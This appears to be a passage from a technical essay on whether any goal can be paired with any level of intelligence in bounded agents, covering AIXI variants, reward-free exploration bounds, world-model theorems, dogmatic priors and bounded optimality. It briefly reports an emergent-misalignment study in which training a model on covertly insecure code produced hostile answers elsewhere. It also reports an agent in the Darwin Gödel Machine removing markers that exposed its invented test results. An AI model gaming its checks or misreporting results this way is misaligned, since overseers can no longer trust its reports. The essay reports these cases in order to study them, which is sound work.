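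Some goals aren't sums of rewards. FB always picks the action with the highest score, and for a sum of rewards some policy of this kind is optimal. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives an example in which the best policy chooses every action with equal probability, and FB may not find it. AIXI with a general utility function isn't limited to sums of rewards.

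All of these agents also had a fixed environment. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, tested such agents on grids of coloured cells whose layout could change. The agents adapted to new rewards on a familiar grid, but their performance collapsed when training included several grids, because they learned an average policy for all the grids. Adding a network that infers the current layout from recent experience restored much of the ability. An agent that accepts many goals in one environment therefore solves only part of AIXI's problem, which is to handle arbitrary goals in unknown environments.

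### How much data it takes to be ready for any reward

FB avoids planning by compressing the reward. Another approach, reward-free exploration, collects enough data to plan accurately for any reward later. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Chi Jin and colleagues, 2020) proved bounds on how much data this takes. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) closed the remaining gap for environments whose rules can differ from step to step.

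Suppose the world has $S$ states and $A$ actions, and each episode lasts $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The learner explores, then receives a reward function, and has to find a policy whose expected total is within ε of the best possible. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes it needs when ε is small is

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{ for one known reward,}\qquad \frac{S^2AH^3}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{ for every possible reward.}$$

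Preparing for every reward takes about $S$ times as much data as preparing for one, where $S$ is the number of states. With 1,000 states, it takes about 1,000 times as much.

A learner that must handle any reward needs the extra data to estimate the probability of each of the $S$ possible next states after each action. For a single reward, it needs only the average value of the next state after each action. If two possible next states are equally good under that reward, it doesn't matter which is more likely, but some other reward will make one much better than the other.

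Most of this extra data becomes unnecessary if the designers can list the possible rewards in advance. The list's length can be at most some fixed power of $S$, $A$ and $H$. With 1,000 states, even a list of a million rewards gives the same leading term as a single reward. The full saving requires very high accuracy, however, because Ridel and Cohen's bound for a list has another term, $S^2AH^4/\epsilon$, which dominates until $\epsilon$ falls below about $1/(SH)$, or 0.0001 for 1,000 states and ten steps.

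A factor of $S$ is small next to the $2^{\ell}$ of Levin search, but $S$ can be huge. A camera with only 100 black-and-white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible images, or about $10^{30}$. No learner can see them all, so it has to assume that similar images lead to similar results, and this assumption may suit some goals better than others. The bounds also cover only data, not the computation the learner needs after exploring to find a new policy for each reward.

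### What an agent with many goals has to know

Reward-free exploration is designed to build a model of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent that achieves enough different goals must have learned such a model, even if nobody designed it to.

These agents' goals consist of steps such as "reach this state eventually" or "be in this state next". A goal can require several steps in order, and the number of steps is its depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

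A bounded agent has a maximum depth $n$ and a failure rate δ. For every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$, its policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$P(\psi\mid\pi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\psi\mid\pi').$$

If the best possible agent would repair the machine or find the engineer 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works internally.

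Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can give such an agent goals and observe its choices can estimate every transition probability of the environment. If an action leads from one state to another with probability $P$, the error of the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a door opens with an unknown probability when the agent pushes it. One could ask the agent to push the door ten times and have it open either at most three times or more than three times, with its first move showing which alternative it has chosen. A competent agent chooses the alternative it is more likely to achieve, so its first move reveals which one that is. Repeating this with other thresholds narrows down the probability that the door opens.

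For $P = 1/2$ and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 would reveal the probability to within 0.07 at depth 1,001. The bound is less informative for rare events. For $P = 0.001$ and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.005 at depth 101, which is five times the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about that event.

The theorem assumes that the agent meets the standard on every goal the method uses, but Richens and colleagues found that this may not be necessary in practice. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

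The result supports part of the argument from AIXI. A model of how the environment responds to actions isn't specific to any goal, so once someone has extracted it, they can use it to plan for other goals in the same environment without collecting more data. An agent that is good at many long tasks therefore has to contain the kind of knowledge that AIXI keeps separate from its goal, even if the two are mixed together in its network.

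The theorem doesn't show that the agent itself can use this knowledge for a new goal. A network may react correctly to the goals it accepts but have no input for any other. Planning with the extracted model could also take far too long in a large environment. The theorem covers only finite, fully observed environments with fixed rules, where the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't apply if the agent can break something permanently.

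We can also learn little from the theorem about agents with a single goal. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the next step can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. AIQI learns only how much reward its actions bring, but it isn't an exception to the theorem, because it has one reward rather than a range of goals it can accept. An agent that has only ever had one goal may lack the knowledge that would make it easy to give it a new one.

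### Goals in words and goals from training

Language models accept goals stated in ordinary words, including many for which nobody could write a reward function. Replacing such a goal takes one sentence, but the effect of that sentence is harder to predict than the effect of changing $z$.

*Propensity Inference* (2026) tested how 12 features of a situation affect the behaviour of 23 language models. These included whether the instructions gave the model a goal, whether goals conflicted, and whether the model's actions were overseen. When a test needed a goal, the experimenters picked one of eight at random. The choice of goal had more similar effects on models of the same family than on models of different families, but the experimenters found these effects otherwise hard to interpret. The same stated goal may therefore affect models differently depending on how their developers trained them.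 The experiment measured what models tend to do with a goal, not how well they achieve it, so it doesn't show whether some of the eight goals made the models less capable.

Further training can give a model a more lasting goal, but it may change other goals too. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set of them. This effect didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the model had apparently learned something about why it was writing it. In an FB agent, by contrast, changing $z$ leaves the other policies as they were.

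A direct test of the argument from AIXI would train several copies of one base model towards opposed objectives, with equal data and computation. For example, one copy could learn to persuade people to save money and another to persuade them to spend it. The experimenters would then measure how well each copy achieves its objective, how well it does on general tests of ability, and whether its other goals have changed. Legg and Veness made a similar comparison for MC-AIXI when they ran every environment a second time with the rewards reversed. Neither of the two experiments on language models compared opposed goals in this way. They show that a goal can have unexpected effects on behaviour, but not whether a language model could serve one goal as competently as its opposite.

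## Which goals a bounded agent can hold

Some of the methods described so far exclude goals for reasons specific to the method, such as AIXItl's need for proofs. Other obstacles affect almost any agent with limited memory and time. A goal can be too long to write down, its expected utility may not exist, or a good plan for it may take too long to find. The agent may also have learned too little that is useful for a new goal, or its initial beliefs may keep it from pursuing the goal at all.

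### A million bits for one goal

There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible histories of 20 bits. A yes-or-no utility function labels each one good or bad, so there are $2^{2^{20}}$ such functions, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

Almost none of these functions has a description much shorter than a plain list of its labels, which takes $2^{20}$ bits, or about a million. There are fewer than $2^n$ programs shorter than $n$ bits, and each defines at most one function. Fewer than $2^{2^{20}-30}$ functions, less than one in a billion, therefore have a program more than 30 bits shorter than the list.

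A million bits is 128 kilobytes, which any phone can store. But each additional bit of history doubles the list. For histories of 40 bits, the list takes up 137 gigabytes, and for 60 bits, 144 petabytes. Four cycles of the Pac-Man game that MC-AIXI played come to 104 bits, and a list covering them would need about $2\times10^{31}$ bits. So a bounded agent can hold only compressible goals, such as "more ones than zeros", whose description is far shorter than the list.

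This gives one meaning to Armstrong's phrase "feasible complexity". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) similarly measures a utility function's complexity by the number of bits needed to specify it on a given machine. One can always design a machine on which a chosen goal has a short program, but the count above holds for every machine, so no machine gives most goals short programs.

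Losing these goals may not seem to matter much, since nobody could state one of them anyway. An agent can also act on a goal without containing it. Suppose a 20-bit history consists of ten cycles, each with one action bit and one percept bit. A policy specifies an action for every possible sequence of earlier percepts, for a total of $1+2+4+\dots+512 = 1{,}023$ actions. Every one of the $2^{2^{20}}$ goals therefore has an optimal policy that fits in 1,023 bits. Someone with the full list and a large computer could work out this policy and install it in a tiny agent. The agent would serve the goal as well as possible, but it couldn't work out a new policy if the environment changed. Its behaviour would also fit an enormous number of other goals, because there are far fewer policies than goals.

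Rewards can also keep the list outside the agent, but then the agent has to learn it. AIXI's prior makes simpler reward functions exponentially more likely, as Genewein and colleagues point out, so AIXI can generalise quickly when the goal is simple. If the labels are random, the agent can't use the reward for one history to predict the reward for any other.

For some goals, an agent's capacity directly limits its score. One such goal is interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove that capacity limits interactivity in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. The agent has to divide its limited capacity between making its behaviour more complex and predicting it better.

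### Goals without an expected utility

"See as many paperclips as possible" is a short goal, but an agent with a universal prior can't use it to compare policies if there is no limit on the number. Peter de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved this under three assumptions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a probability above zero, and a program can calculate a minimum for each of these probabilities.
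- The utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
- For any number, a program can find a finite series of percepts that guarantees a utility above that number.

The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If the utility also has no lower limit in the same sense, the expected utility is always undefined.

The reason is that a slightly longer program can describe a vastly larger number. Suppose a 100-bit environment program shows the agent 1,000 paperclips, and 20 more bits are enough to replace any number $N$ with $2^N$. The first program has a weight of about $8\times10^{-31}$ and adds less than $10^{-27}$ to the expected utility. The 120-bit program has about a millionth of that weight, but it shows $2^{1000}$ paperclips and adds about $10^{265}$. The 140-bit program adds far more, and each further 20 bits increases the contribution again.

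De Blanc's proof uses numbers that outgrow every computable function infinitely often. The probabilities of the environments that produce them shrink no faster than some computable function, so probability times utility is at least 1 for infinitely many environments, and the sum doesn't converge. More experience doesn't fix this, because each of these environments first reproduces everything the agent has seen so far. Their outputs also don't depend on the agent's actions, so the same problem arises for every policy.

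An agent with limited time considers only finitely many environments, so the expected utility it calculates is always finite. But the environment with the most extreme utilities dominates that total, and with a little more time the answer may change completely. AIXItl would have a different problem if no utility is negative. The true value of every policy is then infinite, so no finite estimate is too high. With a long enough limit on proofs, programs could pass AIXItl's proof check with almost any estimate, and AIXItl would take the action of the program with the highest one, whatever that action was.

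De Blanc says the simplest solution is a bounded utility function, for which the sum always converges. But this changes the goal. If $n$ paperclips have a utility of $n/(n+1000)$, a thousand are worth 0.5 and a million about 0.999, so the agent will prefer a certain thousand to an even chance of a million or nothing. An agent that simply counted paperclips would take the gamble, because it averages 500,000 paperclips.

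One could also leave out some computable environments, or use an uncomputable utility function. For example, a utility function equal to the length of the shortest program that outputs the series of percepts has no upper limit, but its expected value is finite. The theorem also covers only goals about the agent's percepts, not goals about the world itself. De Blanc considers this restriction perhaps the most questionable assumption, and compares it to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of about them.

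The continuity condition that Wyeth and Hutter need for an optimal policy already excludes de Blanc's unbounded goals in many cases. If each percept can take only finitely many values, as with a digital camera, every continuous utility function is bounded.

### When the history breaks off

Even a bounded, continuous utility function doesn't fully determine what an agent should do, because some environment programs stop producing percepts. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the environment stops before giving the reward. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on.

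Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. If a break means death, always choosing action 2 has a value of only 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If the agent instead treats a break as ignorance, it assumes the worst possible continuation. The lowest possible reward is 1, so it assumes it will keep getting 1 after a break. Always choosing action 2 then has a value of 4/3, so the agent chooses action 2. The rewards and the environment are the same in both cases, and the two interpretations give different values here only because 0 isn't a possible reward.

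With negative rewards, a program also generally can't approach the value from below under the death interpretation. It can if the agent instead assumes the worst continuation and the utility function is continuous, nonnegative and lower semicomputable. Adding a large enough constant makes any bounded utility nonnegative and changes every policy's value by the same amount. A program can therefore approach the value from below for both a sum of discounted rewards and its exact opposite. Agents with these two goals make different assumptions about a break, though, because each assumes what would be worst for its own goal.

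AIXItl needs lower semicomputable values for its claims, but Leike's simpler method needs only estimates that eventually converge. Leike's method can therefore handle discounted negative rewards, even under the death interpretation, by estimating gains and losses separately and subtracting the losses from the gains.

### The shortest and the longest route

A goal can be short, bounded and easy to evaluate, and still be very hard to plan for. A robot might have a complete map of 50 towns and the roads between them. One owner wants the shortest route from home to the coast, and another wants the longest one that visits no town twice. The robot can check the length of a finished route in a few dozen steps. If it considers only routes without repeats, the second goal is the first with its sign reversed.

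To find the shortest route, the planner works outward from home and stores the shortest distance found so far to each town. One number per town is enough, because every part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route. A simple version of this method takes about $50^2 = 2{,}500$ steps.

This doesn't work for the longest route. Take four towns, A, B, C and D, at the corners of a square, with a road along each side. The longest route from A to B is A–D–C–B. Its first part is A–D, but the longest route from A to D is A–B–C–D. The planner can't start with that route, because it already passes through B.

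The planner therefore has to store which towns each partial route has visited, and 50 towns have $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, possible combinations. A standard exact method takes about $50^2\cdot2^{50}$ steps. At a billion steps a second, that takes 89 years, while finding the shortest route takes 2.5 microseconds. With 100 towns, the exact method takes about $10^{34}$ steps, compared with about $10^4$ for finding the shortest route.

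A cleverer method might help, but finding the longest route is NP-hard. If a method could solve every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of towns), then every problem whose answers are quick to check could also be solved in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, and the 3-SAT algorithms from October 2026 are still far too slow to qualify.

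NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and some maps are easy. If all roads are one-way and no route leads back to its start, the longest route is as easy to find as the shortest. The robot may also quickly find a fairly long route on a difficult map. So it can sometimes achieve the second goal or come close, but with the same map and computer it is much worse at the second goal than at the first. AIXI would be equally good at both, because its definition doesn't count planning time.

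*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) suggests measuring a goal's complexity by the length of its description or by the computation it requires. These measures can disagree widely, since the two routes have descriptions of about the same length but require very different amounts of computation.

One can still ask for the best program that a particular machine can run, a standard called bounded optimality. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* introduces this standard because no real program can act perfectly rationally in a non-trivial environment, where the next percept usually arrives before the program can find the best action. The best program a machine can run to find long routes in one second is bounded-optimal by definition, even if its routes are much shorter than the longest possible route.

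Some goals also require many actions, however good the planning. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) proves a lower bound for programs that choose every action by calling an AI model. If the goal takes at least $L$ actions and each call costs at least $c$ tokens on average, then succeeding with probability $\theta$ costs at least

$$c\,L\,\theta$$

tokens on average. For a goal that needs 200 actions at 500 tokens each, a 90% chance of success costs at least 90,000 tokens. With a budget of 45,000, no program can succeed more than 45% of the time.

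### A new goal for an old agent

When the goal changes, a model-based agent can keep what it has learned about the world, while a model-free agent may have to start again. For example, suppose a robot can move in four directions in a building with 1,000 positions. It has learned to find its charger, and its owner now wants it to go to the mail room.

A model-based robot has a table of where each of the 4,000 moves leads. It can learn a new route without moving, by replacing the reward for the charger with one for the mail room and recalculating the value of every position. If no position is more than 60 moves from the mail room, the recalculation takes about $60\cdot 4{,}000 = 240{,}000$ calculations, or less than a millisecond on a computer that does a billion a second.

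A model-free robot has a table of 4,000 values, one for each move. A value of 0.8 means that the move is good for getting to the charger, but the table doesn't record where the move leads, so the robot can't use it to work out the way to the mail room. If the robot has to try each move 20 times, at one second per try, learning new values for the mail room takes about 22 hours. In the meantime, the old values send it to the charger.

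The difference is smaller if the model-free robot has recorded its past moves, because the recordings serve much the same purpose as a model. The robot can attach the new rewards to the recordings and retrain on them, which takes computation but no new experience.

The advantage of a model has limits too. If the robot never went to the basement while looking for its charger, its model doesn't cover the basement. And if the owner only rewards it for reaching the right room, without telling it which room that is, even a model-based robot has to search for the reward.

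It is often unclear whether a neural network agent has a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, and that even a policy that only outputs actions can count as having an implicit world model. Richens and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks trained without an explicit model may learn one anyway, and may even plan with it. They contrast this with the older view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one.

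So "model-free" describes an agent's training, not necessarily what it knows. Hidden knowledge makes it easier to give the agent a new goal only if the agent can use that knowledge for the goal or someone can extract it.

### A prior that overrides the goal

AIXI's prior depends on its reference machine, the universal computer that defines how long each program is. In theory, this choice matters little for prediction. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that two such priors never differ by more than a constant factor, so researchers usually treat the choice as insignificant. If changing the machine makes the shortest program for a source seven bits longer, the bound on Solomonoff's total squared error rises by only about 2.4.

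There is no such guarantee for AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however bad. They start from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$, and define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever deviates, $\nu$ gives it a reward of 0 forever. The new prior is

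$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as universal.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights, and the agent keeps assigning $\nu$ probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it expects an average reward of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ from deviating. It therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

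For example, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01 and let $\pi$ be "always press left". Pressing left gives a reward of 0.1 each time, and pressing right would give 1. Once the agent has learned the reward for left, it expects 0.1 from left and at most 0.0099 from right. It therefore presses left forever and never learns that right gives a higher reward.

In another example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this dogmatic prior predicts worse than random guessing. But if it maximizes only the next reward, it predicts well, because a threat to later rewards has no effect on it.

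The agent's goal in these examples is still to maximise reward, but its prior largely determines what it does. Leike and Hutter show that if the agent's lifetime is finite, then for any policy, some universal prior makes that policy the only optimal one. We therefore need to know an agent's prior as well as its utility function to predict how it will act.

The same prior can also affect opposite goals very differently. In the two-button example, an agent that wants as little reward as possible presses right immediately, because $\nu$ predicts that this leads to a reward of 0 forever. It gets a reward of 1, which shows that $\nu$ is wrong, and from then on it can learn normally. The agent that wants more reward never discovers that $\nu$ is wrong.

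Allowing only machines that can easily simulate an ordinary one would not exclude such priors. Leike and Hutter calculate that with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, programs for the ordinary machine become only seven bits longer on the dogmatic one. Describing the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one is also easy if $\pi$ is simple. The rule would also require someone to choose the ordinary machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by looking at how easily universal computers simulate one another, but the calculation had no solution.

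Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that a mixture over all universal machines allows the same class of priors as before. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the choice of machine matters little if everyone agrees on one that keeps the constants small. Such an agreement would help with comparing predictors, but people would still have to make sure the machine isn't dogmatic.

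Another solution is to make the agent explore. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. In the two-button example, about one draw in a hundred would be something other than $\nu$, so the agent would probably try the right button eventually. MC-AIXI and AIQI have some protection because they sometimes act at random. But if the threat is real, the agent loses all its future rewards by experimenting once. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, another exploring agent, has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

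### Why the machine matters more to a bounded agent

With unlimited computation, a predictor eventually recovers from an unsuitable reference machine. With an approximate predictor, the error can be much larger. Li and Teng consider two machines on which the shortest program for any source differs by at most $c$ bits. They train a predictor on the prior of one machine, with an average excess loss of $\eta$ bits, and test it on environments drawn from the prior of the other. Apart from constant factors, the change of machine adds at most

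$$c + 4^{c}\,\eta$$

to the average squared error. An exact predictor has $\eta = 0$, so only the first term remains. With $\eta = 0.001$, the second term soon dominates:

| Difference between the machines | Exact predictor | Additional error from approximation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 5 | About 1 |
| 10 bits | 10 | About 1,000 |
| 15 bits | 15 | About 1 million |

These are upper limits, and a real predictor may do much better. The power of 4 arises because an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to $2^c$ through its own program, and by up to another $2^c$ through the total used to normalize the weights.

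A search with a deadline has a similar problem. If changing the machine lengthens a one-microsecond program from 30 bits to 40, Levin search may take 13 days to find it instead of 18 minutes. With a one-hour deadline, the search may never find the program, however many times it is repeated.

The choice of machine therefore affects which goals a bounded agent can achieve, as the choice of instructions did in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. Training data have the same effect on a neural network.

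### The methods compared

The table lists the main methods, with the most important drawbacks and exclusions of each. The symbols are the same as in earlier sections.

| Method | Where the goal is entered | What is excluded | Main cost | Built? | Cost of a new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Sum of rewards, or a utility function $u$ | Utility functions that aren't continuous | Not computable | No | A new $u$ |
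| Levin search | Checker $g$ | Goals without a fast check | Up to $2^{\ell}$ times the running time of the program it finds | Yes, for small puzzles | One edit and a new search |
| Hutter's fastest algorithm | Specification $p^*$ | Goals without a precise definition | A factor of 5, plus about $10^{309}$ steps for a 1,000-bit proof | No | One edit and a new proof search |
| Gödel machine | Axioms for the utility function | Improvements without a proof | No limit on the time to find a proof | Only in part | An edit before the start; later, a restart |
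| Darwin Gödel Machine | Benchmark and scoring function | Goals that don't allow many trials | About two weeks for a run on SWE-bench | Yes | A new benchmark and often most of a new run |
| AIXItl | Value in the condition VA | Goals without provable claims inside the limits | $2^{l}\cdot t$ steps per cycle, after a setup of about $2^{l_P}$ | No | A new setup |
| UCAI | Rewards | Worlds that its environment language can't describe | Exponential in program length and planning distance | No | A new source of rewards, then learning |
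| MC-AIXI | Reward bits in each percept | Rewards that depend on bits older than $D$ or arrive after the horizon | Up to 25,000 simulations per action in tests | Yes, for small tasks | Relearning the reward trees |
| AIQI | Rewards | Rewards more than $H$ cycles away | Many cycles of experience, some with random actions | Yes, for small tasks | Relearning everything |
| Trained predictor with a planner | Function that scores simulated futures | Goals that lead to situations missing from the training data | Training, plus a search through simulated futures | The predictors, yes | One edit, and perhaps new data |
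| Goal-conditioned agent | Target given as an input | Goals of a kind it hasn't trained on | Training on many targets | Yes | A new target |
| FB agent | Vector $z$ | Differences between rewards that $d$ numbers can't express | Training a whole family of policies | Yes | Seconds, often with a lower score |
| Language model with a prompt | Words in the prompt | Tasks with no probability in the training data | Pretraining | Yes | A new sentence, with less predictable effects |

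## What the cases show about the orthogonality thesis

Defenders and critics of the orthogonality thesis often argue past each other, because the thesis can mean at least three things:

1. For every tractable goal, some capable agent with limited resources could exist.
2. Agents with different goals can be equally capable.
3. One can replace an agent's goal at no cost.

The existence claim is closest to Bostrom's wording. Predictions about which agents would win a competition also depend on the equal-capability claim. The free-replacement claim matters to anyone who hopes to correct an agent's goal after building it. AIXI comes close to satisfying all three, but only because its definition puts no limit on computation.

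### The best program a machine can run

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed bounded optimality in 1995 because they thought the existing standards for AI agents were either impossible to meet or of little practical use. Perfect rationality is out of reach for real programs in all but trivial environments. A weaker standard asks only that a program eventually find the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program can meet it and still take $10^{50}$ times too long over a move. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* asks instead for the best program that a given machine can run:

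$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that fit on machine $M$, and $V$ is the average utility a program achieves in the environments $\mathbf{E}$. The environment keeps running while the program computes, so computation time affects utility. For example, a chess program loses if its clock runs out before it finds a good move.

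A machine with 8 megabytes of program memory has $2^{26}$ bits, so at most $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs could fit in it. Because this number is finite, for every utility function at least one program scores at least as high as all the others. This holds even where AIXI has no optimal policy. In the earlier example, an agent can press a button once and gets $1-1/t$ for pressing it at time $t$, so it always does better to wait one more step. On a finite machine, there is a longest time that a program can wait and still press the button, and a program that waits that long is optimal.

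Every goal still has a best agent under a resource bound, but that agent may be useless. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a program can choose among three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If a mail-sorting machine has 6 seconds for each letter, its best program runs the 5-second procedure. If it has only 1 second, none of the procedures finishes, so all programs get the same score and each is bounded-optimal.

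The best program also needn't contain its goal. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as the designer's measure of success, which the program may or may not represent. Under Armstrong's looser test, an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A program that makes ice cream wherever it starts passes, even if nobody can find a description of ice cream in its code.

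### Agents that people could build

Armstrong accepts that AIXI's computable variants need impractical resources, so he argues separately about agents that could exist in our world. He imagines an impossible super-agent, like AIXI, that has some goal $G$ and designs a real-world AI to achieve it. The super-agent would find the most effective design, and that design could be built.

This argument is a narrative version of bounded optimality and has the same gap, because it shows that a best design exists but not that the design works well. To close the gap, Armstrong lists what someone who denies the thesis would have to believe about $G$. For example, they would have to believe that a highly motivated human society with huge resources would fail to design an efficient AI with that goal, even after a million years, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one.

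These claims are hard to believe about paperclips, since people already make paperclips efficiently. For some other goals, it is quite believable that the society would at least fail to achieve them fully. Finding the longest route through 100 towns, for example, seems to be a goal "of feasible complexity", since it has a short description and anyone can quickly check a route's length. Yet the standard exact method would take about 400 million years at $10^{18}$ steps a second. The society could still build an AI that finds fairly long routes. Whether this AI counts as efficient depends on what one compares it with.

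Armstrong then asks which goals people could give a human-level AI, assuming they can build one. They could start with human goals, which range from those of saints to those of serial killers. To give it other goals, they could combine two subroutines in one program. The first does the work, and its only goal is to survive or to earn an internal reward. The second, which doesn't have to be intelligent, measures progress towards a goal $G$ and rewards or punishes the first accordingly, much as employers pay people to do things they would never do for their own sake.

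The construction needs a measure of $G$ that it can compute in time, just as Levin search needs a fast checker. The worker may also find a way to satisfy the measure without achieving $G$, as one agent did in the Darwin Gödel Machine when it removed the markers meant to expose its invented test results. The construction therefore covers easily measurable goals, and Armstrong describes its range the same way.

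Armstrong distinguishes two views that oppose the orthogonality thesis for AI more intelligent than people. "Convergence" is the view that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a few goals. "Incompleteness" is the weaker view that large categories of goals would be out of reach. Convergence is hard to defend because designers have their own goals and would try to prevent it, so they would have to fail almost every time, even when they know the danger. Armstrong concedes that this argument works less well against incompleteness, which would also contradict the thesis if true.

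Another of Armstrong's arguments uses an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal $G$ could ask the Oracle what each possible decision would lead to, then choose the one that best achieves $G$. Together they would be a superintelligence with goal $G$.

But the human-level AI needs more from the Oracle than accurate predictions. A plan made of 100 yes-or-no choices has about $10^{30}$ versions, and the AI can't ask about each one. The Oracle would have to suggest good plans for $G$, so it would already need to be good at planning for $G$. Armstrong thinks any superintelligence must have a general skill at planning. It may well have some, but the trained agents that reached three corners of a square and mostly missed the fourth show that planning ability can be uneven.

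Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build. He concludes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on their final goals.

### As tractable as its goal

Yudkowsky defends the stronger claim that an agent with a goal is as tractable as the goal itself. If aliens credibly offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. They would still remember to eat, and would do research if it led to more paperclips. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same questions about what leads to more paperclips, so it should be able to do at least as well.

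The condition excludes goals that nobody could achieve for any payment. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the goal of making a certain 512-bit code, computed from the quantum state of the universe, equal zero as often as possible. If the code behaves like a random number, it has a probability of about $7\times10^{-155}$ of equaling zero each time. Some program is still bounded-optimal for this goal, but it does no better than chance.

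The condition also changes what equal capability means. A robot that wants the longest route between towns will be less successful than one that wants the shortest, so agents with different goals aren't equally successful at achieving them. But a robot that someone pays to find the longest route has the same difficulty. Yudkowsky claims that wanting the goal adds no further difficulty, and this example doesn't contradict that.

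Failures of particular designs don't refute the orthogonality thesis, because it requires only that some suitable agent is possible. In the example where AIXItl has to guess, a person would press the left button at once, so the difficulty lies in AIXItl. Yudkowsky notes that AIXItl's goals can only be direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward, and that it would be hard to give it the goal of creating massive diamonds. Armstrong cites AIXItl as support for the thesis, while Yudkowsky uses it as an example of a design that isn't compatible with every goal.

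The orthogonality thesis would be true by definition if every difficulty in pursuing a goal counted as part of the goal. Yudkowsky avoids this by counting only the difficulty of searching for actions in the outside world, so it would be evidence against the thesis if some goals were especially hard to keep while an agent rewrites itself.

The construction by Fallenstein and Soares that allows unlimited rewrites is slight evidence of such a difference, because it works only for statements such as "nothing bad happens up to a given time". Goals of avoiding something fit this form better than goals of eventually achieving something, though this may just be a limitation of the construction. Yudkowsky reports that by early 2017 there were designs for self-trusting agents with a free choice of utility function, but their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements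 they considered. A quantity that grows like $2^{2^n}$ passes $10^{19}$ at $n=6$.

Yudkowsky challenges critics to explain why researchers could make such an algorithm efficient for protecting sentient life but not for making paperclips. The AI researcher Paul Christiano isn't convinced that the burden of proof lies with the critics. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano (2015) says the only robust argument for the thesis is that agents with unlimited computation are probably orthogonal, which "doesn't speak to efficiency".

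Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how much efficiency the thesis requires. Yudkowsky proposes that it is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources. Christiano had assumed that the efficiency gap should shrink towards zero as agents become more sophisticated. Even if 50% were enough, Christiano would call the thesis "very likely" but not 99% certain.

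In the discussion below Yudkowsky's article, Christiano suggests several ways the orthogonality thesis could fail. An agent might have to work constantly to stop internal processes that promote their own spread instead of its goal. A complicated goal might also take more work to communicate to every part of a large system. Christiano thinks human values are much more likely to be an exception than a goal like making paperclips, so a failure of the thesis would probably be bad news.

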